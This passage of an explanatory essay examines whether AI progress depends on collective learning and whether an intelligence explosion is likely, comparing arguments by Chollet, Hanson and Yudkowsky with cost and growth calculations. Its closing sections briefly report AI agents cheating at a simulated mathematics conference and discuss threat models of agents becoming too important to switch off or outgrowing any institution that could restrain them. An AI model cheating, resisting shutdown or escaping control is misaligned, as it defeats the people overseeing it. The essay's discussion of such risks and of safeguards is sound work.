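A digital version of Simon's watchmaker Tempus could save his work after every part and lose almost nothing when the telephone rang. But dividing a problem into parts also makes it easier for any learner to search for a solution, as when someone tests a recipe one step at a time. Simon's argument is therefore a good reason to expect complex knowledge to come in parts, but not to expect each part to need a different mind.

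### Other agents as a source of new problems

Even a learner with plenty of time and memory can run out of things to learn. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues explain that an AI system learning by trial and error in a small, unchanging world eventually settles on one way of behaving. It then repeats the same actions in the same situations and gets no new data. Its designers can reward it for exploring, but exploring leaves less time for using what it already knows, and the designers still have to decide which direction it should explore.

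Other agents can provide that direction. When many animals use the same food source, it becomes crowded, and those that find another do better. When cheetahs get faster, their prey must get faster too, which puts pressure on the cheetahs. Each animal only tries to use its abilities well, but this changes the problems that others face. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues call the result "compounding innovation".

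Copies with identical goals would not be rivals in this way, which removes the cost of conflict but may also remove a source of new data. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues see a similar trade-off in evolution. When individuals merge into a unified group, as cells did in animals and insects did in colonies, they tend to become simpler, and some specialised insects have smaller brains. This may limit how much new data the group generates. Humans have partly avoided the problem because they move freely between overlapping groups and don't belong entirely to any one.

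The case for compounding innovation comes mostly from biology and human history. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues concede that AI methods with several agents had not achieved it, and that each mechanism they discuss had been only partly successful by itself. Any learner needs new problems, but other minds are only one source of them. A single learner can also look for them in the physical world, which is large and changing, and developers can make copies of a learner compete when that is useful, as they did when AlphaZero played against itself.

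### Paying for diversity

Identical copies of an AI model tend to make correlated errors, so a million of them may be little more reliable than one. Genewein and colleagues think that human groups gain mainly from working in parallel and from their members' different specialities. They consider it an open question whether copies of one model that differ only in their instructions can gain much from diversity. They say that specialisation in today's groups of AI agents is often superficial, and that the gains often come from working in parallel.

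Developers can create deeper differences by training some copies further, but that costs money. If they make *k* specialised versions and spend *S* on each, the cost per copy rises to

(*F* + *kS*)/*n* + *c*.

The table leaves out running costs and assumes a million copies, $1 billion for the original training and $1 million for each specialised version.

| Specialised versions | Training cost per copy |
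|---|---|
| None | $1,000 |
| 100 | $1,100 |
| 1,000 | $2,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

Moderate diversity is cheap. In the last row, each copy has its own specialised training and costs about 1,000 times as much as a copy without any, but only about a thousandth of what training it from scratch would cost.

Specialised versions of a model would also find it harder to learn from each other. Once their weights have changed in different ways, averaging those weights could damage what each version has learned. The versions would have to exchange messages or records instead, which brings back some of the difficulty of human communication. Developers therefore have to choose between copies similar enough to merge and copies different enough to detect each other's mistakes.

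Keeping copies of an AI system apart may sometimes be useful even when sharing takes no effort. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues describe AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game *StarCraft II* and trained against several separate pools of opponents. Each pool forced it to learn particular strategies, so it could still handle many kinds of opponent and eventually rivalled champion players. In Derex and Boyd's virus game, too, the groups that shared everything from the start never found both of the ingredients they needed.

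### What slow speech may be good for

In *Living Together* (2017), the machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence argues that slow communication has shaped how people think. He divides how much a mind computes by how much it can tell others and calls the result the "embodiment factor".

| | Desktop computer | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | 10 billion | about 10¹⁸ |
| Bits communicated per second | 1 billion | about 100 |
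| Embodiment factor | 10 | about 10¹⁶ |

If each operation produced one bit worth passing on, a person would need about 300 million years to communicate one second of their own computation, compared with ten seconds for a computer.

The figure for the brain is very uncertain because it estimates the computing power needed to simulate a brain, which nobody has done. *The AI Moment*, a set of teaching notes based on Lawrence's later book, uses an estimate about 60 times lower. The gap between people and computers is so large that using the lower estimate hardly affects the comparison.

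Another set of course notes, *R255*, gives the extreme case of Jean-Dominique Bauby, a French magazine editor who, after a stroke, could communicate only by blinking. He managed about 12 bits, or one word, every two minutes. An ordinary speaker is about 1,000 times as fast, but a computer network is about ten million times as fast as the speaker.

Lawrence argues that each person needs a detailed model of the world and of other people because people can share so little of what they think. In his example, a woman has just lost her mother. Her partner comes home, says nothing and goes to make her favourite hot drink. When she hears the kettle, she bursts into tears because she realises that her partner knows. She can infer this from a sound that carries hardly any information because the two understand each other so well.

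Genewein and colleagues report that Lawrence has since applied this argument to machines. Humans have to reduce what they know to a hierarchy of abstractions so that they can plan and communicate. Machines can exchange so much detail that they may not need such abstractions, and so may never learn to form them. An astronomer who has to describe a million observations to a colleague has a good reason to look for a law that summarises them, while a computer can send all the observations. If Lawrence is right, slow communication limits what learners can share but also pushes them to form abstractions, and copies that exchange raw weights could lose that benefit.

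Learners also have reasons to summarise besides communication. A model that can't store all its training data has to find regularities in it, and any learner needs regularities to predict something it has not seen before. Genewein and colleagues also note that models trained on human data can, at least to some degree, reason with human abstractions, but are unsure whether this is enough. Claude's idea of imitating repeated zeros with theta lifts suggests that a model can apply abstractions in a new way, though those abstractions came from mathematicians who had to explain their work to each other. If a narrow channel turns out to be useful, developers can impose one by making copies of a model describe their findings in words before sharing anything else, whereas people have no comparable way to widen theirs.

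## What the dependence would mean for the speed of AI progress

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence caused by AI systems improving AI systems. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) describes a common version, in which superintelligence arrives soon after AI systems take over AI research. If general intelligence depends on collective learning, that prediction may be wrong, because societies usually need many people and a long time to learn anything difficult.

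### The case against an explosion

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created Keras, a popular software library for neural networks, argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible. *Limits to Learning* and the economist Robin Hanson give related arguments. Together they make a case with four premises and a conclusion:

1. What a mind can do depends on its upbringing, culture and tools as well as its brain.
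2. Even an exceptional individual can't get far ahead of its society, so a problem as hard as designing better AI takes many agents and a long time.
3. AI systems face the same limits.
4. If one part of the process speeds up, slower parts hold it back.
5. Therefore, no AI system can improve itself so quickly that it leaves the rest of civilisation behind.

Chollet argues for the first two steps in an essay that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, quotes passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He writes that children who grow up outside human culture don't develop human intelligence, and that people with very high IQs don't take over the world or solve its biggest problems. No individual has built an AI more intelligent than a person, although civilisation may eventually. Chollet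 thinks such an AI would also be unable to build a better one by itself.

Chollet's evidence for step 4 comes mostly from science. In *The Singularity is not coming*, he argues that scientific progress is linear even though the number of scientists and engineers has grown exponentially. He thinks physics advanced about as much from 1950 to 2000 as it had from 1900 to 1950. Nobody has a unit for measuring scientific progress, so this comparison is partly a judgment. Later, in AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he conceded that systems can improve themselves repeatedly, but said that improving one part makes another part the bottleneck.

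*Limits to Learning* gives the best argument for step 3, that every mind needs data from the world. It asks whether you would rather have an IQ of 400 or all the research papers of the next 50 years. It also argues that an AI could learn to modify itself only by trial and error, and that an error could destroy it. This danger is smaller than it sounds, because engineers can test the change on a copy.

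Hanson told Open Philanthropy (2016) that intelligence probably consists of many separate abilities, much as an economy consists of many industries. Google's software, for example, gave it a large advantage in its own industry but a small one compared with the world economy. Hanson therefore doubts that any single insight could let one AI project outcompete everyone else.

But he does expect rapid growth. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes his forecast that the world economy will probably go through a decade-long transition some time in the next few centuries, and may then double every few months. An economy that doubles every three months grows 16-fold in a year. Today's economy, which he says doubles about every 15 years, grows by less than 5% a year. The need for many contributors may therefore limit how far one of them can get ahead without limiting how fast they all advance.

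### Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet

In MIRI's reply to Chollet, its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts that people need other people to develop normally, but doubts that this tells us much about other minds (step 1). Human vision also fails to develop properly without light in childhood. Light and the company of other humans were always present as humans evolved, so development could come to depend on both. An engineer might find another way to provide what a child gets from its surroundings.

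Chollet also cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no method of solving problems beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replies that the real world has patterns, so a method can be general enough to learn most of the ones that matter. He illustrates this with Laplace's rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule puts the chance of heads on the next flip at

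(*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2).

Someone who already knows that a coin lands heads 73% of the time has a head start over someone who must learn this by flipping it. A learner using Laplace's rule begins with an estimate of 50%, but after 73 heads and 27 tails it estimates 74/102, or 72.5%. It could learn the bias of a different coin equally well. Inherited knowledge can therefore save time without being permanently necessary. How much time it saves depends on how long each flip takes. If each flip were a five-year drug trial, the head start would save many years.

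Yudkowsky mainly disputes step 2. AlphaGo Zero overtook human civilisation at Go in only three days, so a single system can sometimes get far ahead of a society. He also cites a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who coordinated online, led by four chess masters. He thinks they worked badly together because speech is such a slow way to connect brains. He also thinks we can infer little about what is possible from the smartest humans, because all humans have nearly the same kind of brain. Similarly, the smartest chimpanzees' inability to build rockets was no guide to whether humans could reach the Moon.

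These examples show that individuals can sometimes outdo societies, but they are weaker evidence about AI research, because Kasparov had learned from the same chess tradition as his opponents and few subjects allow as much practice as Go. Yudkowsky, though, sees no sharp difference between learning Go and learning to do science. Whether he is right about AI depends largely on how much of AI research resembles a game that a computer can play against itself.

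On step 4, Yudkowsky points out that world economic output has grown exponentially because people keep finding ways around bottlenecks. This is a good answer to Chollet's claim that self-improving systems can't grow exponentially in practice. But exponential growth can be as slow as a few percent a year, which wouldn't be an explosion.

### Does AI have to repeat the human path?

Other critics accept that collective learning made humans intelligent and reject only step 3, the claim that AI faces the same limits. They argue that humans needed to learn from each other because human brains are small and human lives are short.

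In the cultural brain hypothesis's computer model, the burden of a brain grows with the square of its size, so one brain of size 40 is as great a burden as 16 brains of size 10. Spreading knowledge over several small brains can therefore be worthwhile, even though they have to spend time learning from each other. But the cost of running an AI model grows roughly in proportion to its size. Four small models cost about as much to run as one that is four times as large, and they would also have to learn from each other.

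A large model has less of an advantage in training. Genewein and colleagues note that developers get the best results by increasing model size and training data together. A model ten times as large, trained on ten times as much data, needs about 100 times as much computation. Developers may therefore have reasons to divide knowledge among several models, though they only need to train each one once, however many copies they run.

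AI systems can also start with the knowledge humans have written down, so they don't have to repeat the thousands of years it took to produce. This is a strong reply, but existing knowledge may take a system only to about the level of the people who wrote it. Beyond that, the system has to make its own discoveries, and the speed of an intelligence explosion depends on how quickly it makes them.

Some people expect AI to take off suddenly because humans did. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* considers the human case a poor guide. It assumes that a brain updates itself twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation. If culture kept only one in 10,000 of these updates, it would still advance about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. Humans gained this advantage when they began to keep what individuals learned, and AI systems already have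 much of it because they train on human writing. But they lose some of what they learn while in use, so a system that kept everything its copies learned might still make a similar but smaller jump.

### One system or a whole economy

In 2008, Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about AI growth on a blog they shared. Yudkowsky based his case on the difference between improving what a mind produces and improving the mind itself. A cat learns throughout its life, but what it learns is lost when it dies. People pass on their knowledge, and one discovery leads to others, but the human brain has hardly changed since farming began. People who worked out better rules for reasoning could not rebuild their brains to follow them. An AI that could redesign itself would not have this limit. Yudkowsky thought the only event of comparable importance was the appearance of the first self-copying molecule.

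Hanson preferred to compare AI with the arrival of humans, farming and industry, each of which greatly increased the rate of growth. He thought farming began when people had accumulated enough knowledge of plants and animals to live in one place. Industry probably needed networks of specialists, which could form only once the economy was large enough. He argued that if Yudkowsky's theory were right, the arrival of humans should have increased growth much more than farming or industry did, but the three increases seem to have been about the same size. The test is fair, but it uses only three events, and Hanson admitted he did not know enough about the first humans to comment on them.

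Hanson also said, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, that most innovation consists of many small steps. This has been true of AI so far. Genewein and colleagues report that algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, largely through many small improvements rather than a few breakthroughs. But this also shows that small steps can add up quickly. In the same conversation, Hanson estimated that human-level AI was at least a century away, which now looks far too long.

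### Three routes to self-improvement

Genewein and colleagues describe three ways AI systems could repeatedly improve AI systems, and compare each with a process that made humans more capable.

The first route, which they call genetic, is to change a system's design, including its code, its training method and the chips it runs on. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes and tests programs, has already found faster ways to multiply matrices and has improved chip circuits. Yudkowsky had this route in mind in 2008. It depends least on collective learning, because one system could in principle redesign itself. Human genes change so slowly that people have hardly used this route since our species appeared, but AI systems can edit code in minutes.

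Systems can also accumulate knowledge that saves effort later, such as proofs, software tools, simulators and notes. Genewein and colleagues call this route memetic, after "meme", a unit of culture. Another agent can use a saved proof immediately, or developers can train the next model on it. AlphaZero improved this way while its design stayed the same. This is collective learning when many agents contribute, but a single system could also build on its own records.

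The cooperative route is division of labour, which does require several agents. Einstein could not have developed general relativity if he had spent his days farming, even with every relevant book. If specialisation lets 80 agents do the work of 100, the other 20 can do something else, and the group produces 25% more. Five such gains would triple the group's output, but if each gain were half the size of the one before, output would rise by only 56%. Genewein and colleagues consider it unclear whether this route will matter much for AI, since today's agents gain mostly from working in parallel.

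They do not say how fast each route could run, but the likely delays are fairly clear.

| Route | Does it need many agents? | Fastest part | Slowest part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the design | No | Editing code, in minutes | Training large models and building chips, in months or years |
| Accumulating knowledge | Not always | Sharing a file, in seconds | Finding and checking something worth sharing |
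| Dividing the work | Yes | Assigning new roles, in seconds | Developing real expertise and combining the results |

Any of these routes could speed up the others. For instance, better designs can produce more useful knowledge, which can lead to better designs. Whether this becomes an explosion depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder. The table assumes that the first doubling of a system's ability takes one year.

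| Time needed for each further doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| Half as long as the one before | 2 years |
| The same | 10 years |
| 20% longer than the one before | 26 years |

In the first row, an infinite number of doublings would take only two years, a pattern called hyperbolic growth. No real system can keep growing that way, and Genewein and colleagues expect growth to slow long before it becomes infinite. But nobody knows at what level of ability growth would slow.

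### Eighteen times as many researchers

Bloom and colleagues found an 18-fold increase in researchers in the chip industry. Genewein and colleagues ask how long the same increase would take with artificial researchers, if an AI system could do a human researcher's job.

They estimate that hardware improves about 1.5-fold a year for the same money, spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms become three times as efficient. Multiplying these gives 11.25, which they round down to 10. This combined measure is called effective compute, because it treats a more efficient algorithm as if it were extra hardware. At tenfold growth a year, the time needed for an 18-fold increase is

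log 18 ÷ log 10 = 1.26 years,

or about 15 months. The chip industry took more than 40 years. A company that already had enough computers could do it within hours by moving them from other work.

The 15-month figure includes growth in spending, so some of the additional researchers would come from spending more. Without that growth, effective compute increases 4.5-fold a year. Artificial researchers would also hinder each other. If ten times as many achieve only three to five times as much, as Ord estimated for AI agents on other tasks, then 18 times as many would do only four to eight times as much work. Doing 18 times as much work would take between 62 and 427 times as many researchers.

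| Assumptions | Time until AI researchers do 18 times as much work |
|---|---|
| Effective compute grows tenfold a year | 1.3 years |
| Spending on hardware stays the same | 1.9 years |
| Spending stays the same and researchers get in each other's way | 2.7 to 4.0 years |

Even the longest of these times is a tenth of what the chip industry needed. But all of them measure researchers' work, not progress.

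Experiments are the most important thing the calculation leaves out. Researchers have to train models to find out whether an idea works, and this uses the same computers that artificial researchers run on. If a laboratory's compute grows tenfold but larger models make each experiment need ten times as much, it can run no more experiments than before. It would have ten times as many artificial researchers sharing the same number of experiments.

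The speed of AI progress also depends on how much of the research consists of waiting for results, which matters more than exactly how fast the researchers think. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky guesses that AI researchers who thought 1,000 times as fast might make progress 50 times as fast. This would be right if about 2% of the work could not speed up. If 10% could not, they would make progress only about ten times as fast.

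A laboratory that adds researchers also needs better tests. Suppose that 1% of proposed changes would really improve an AI system, and that all of these pass a test, along with 5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 proposals, ten good ones and about 50 useless ones pass. With 18 times as many proposals, 18 times as many of each pass, so still only about one in six of the changes that pass is useful. If good ideas become ten times rarer, that falls to about one in 50, so returns diminish more than they would from the scarcity of good ideas alone.

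Other omissions could mean that progress would be faster. Some estimates of the growth in algorithmic efficiency are twice as high, and artificial researchers might increase that growth further. They might also choose experiments better and so need fewer. Genewein and colleagues consider it a strong assumption that hundreds of thousands of artificial researchers would make hardly any difference. Naam's doubts about large groups of agents concern the hardest breakthroughs, but much AI progress has come from smaller improvements that many researchers can look for at once.

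The chip industry's history therefore gives little reason to expect a shortage of researchers to slow AI research. The need to run experiments and tests is more likely to slow it, and would slow a single brilliant system as well as a large group.

### What to expect and how to prepare

The disagreement is about how fast AI will improve and whether one system will get far ahead, and the two questions can have different answers.

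| Expectation | Likely signs in the next few years | Useful preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual progress by many systems (Chollet, *Limits to Learning*) | AI does more research, but major advances come no faster | Build institutions for AI agents and improve them as problems appear |
| Rapid progress by many systems (Hanson) | Advances come faster, but rivals soon match them | Build the same institutions sooner |
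| Rapid progress by one system (Yudkowsky) | One system improves faster than rivals can copy it | Test and control the system before it outgrows its institutions |

*Limits to Learning* warns that gradual progress could still be dangerous, because groups of AI agents could come to run part of the economy, develop their own culture and become too important for people to switch off. It recommends the methods that societies use to restrain powerful people, such as the separation of powers and incentives to cooperate. Evans and colleagues also expect the next intelligence explosion to involve many agents living and working with people.

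There is some evidence that such institutions could help. When AI agents cheated at the simulated mathematics conference, others protested and organised a boycott, but had no power to stop it. Genewein and colleagues report that the researchers who ran the conference think the protesters could have contained the cheating if they had been able to punish it or alert a human. The protesters would also need protection from agents that tried to persuade them to cheat.

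Separation of powers works only if the institutions holding those powers are independent of one another. A court, a police force and an auditor that are all copies of one model may share its goals as well as its mistakes, and would then offer little protection against that model.

Yudkowsky worries that a system might become so capable that no institution could restrain it, in which case people would have to make it safe beforehand. *Limits to Learning* replies that a system would have to fail conspicuously many times before it learned to do anything as difficult as taking over the world. The attack on Hugging Face was one such failure, and investigators learned from it. But it doesn't show whether later failures will be as easy to notice, or how many there will be.

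Some measures would be useful in either case. Genewein and colleagues mention licences for systems trained with very large amounts of computation, compulsory tests before release and accident reporting. They also expect economic and military competition to make governments reluctant to slow development. They mainly advise measuring continually how much AI speeds up AI research, and revising forecasts often.

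Such measurements may not give much warning. If a system's ability doubles in the first year, an observer can't tell whether the next doubling will take half as long or 20% longer. After 18 months, ability would be four times its starting level in the faster case and 2.7 times in the slower one, a difference that an imprecise test could easily miss. Six months later, the faster system would have doubled as many more times as its computers and experiments allowed. A government that waited for clear evidence of an explosion would then have only a few months to build institutions that usually take years to build.
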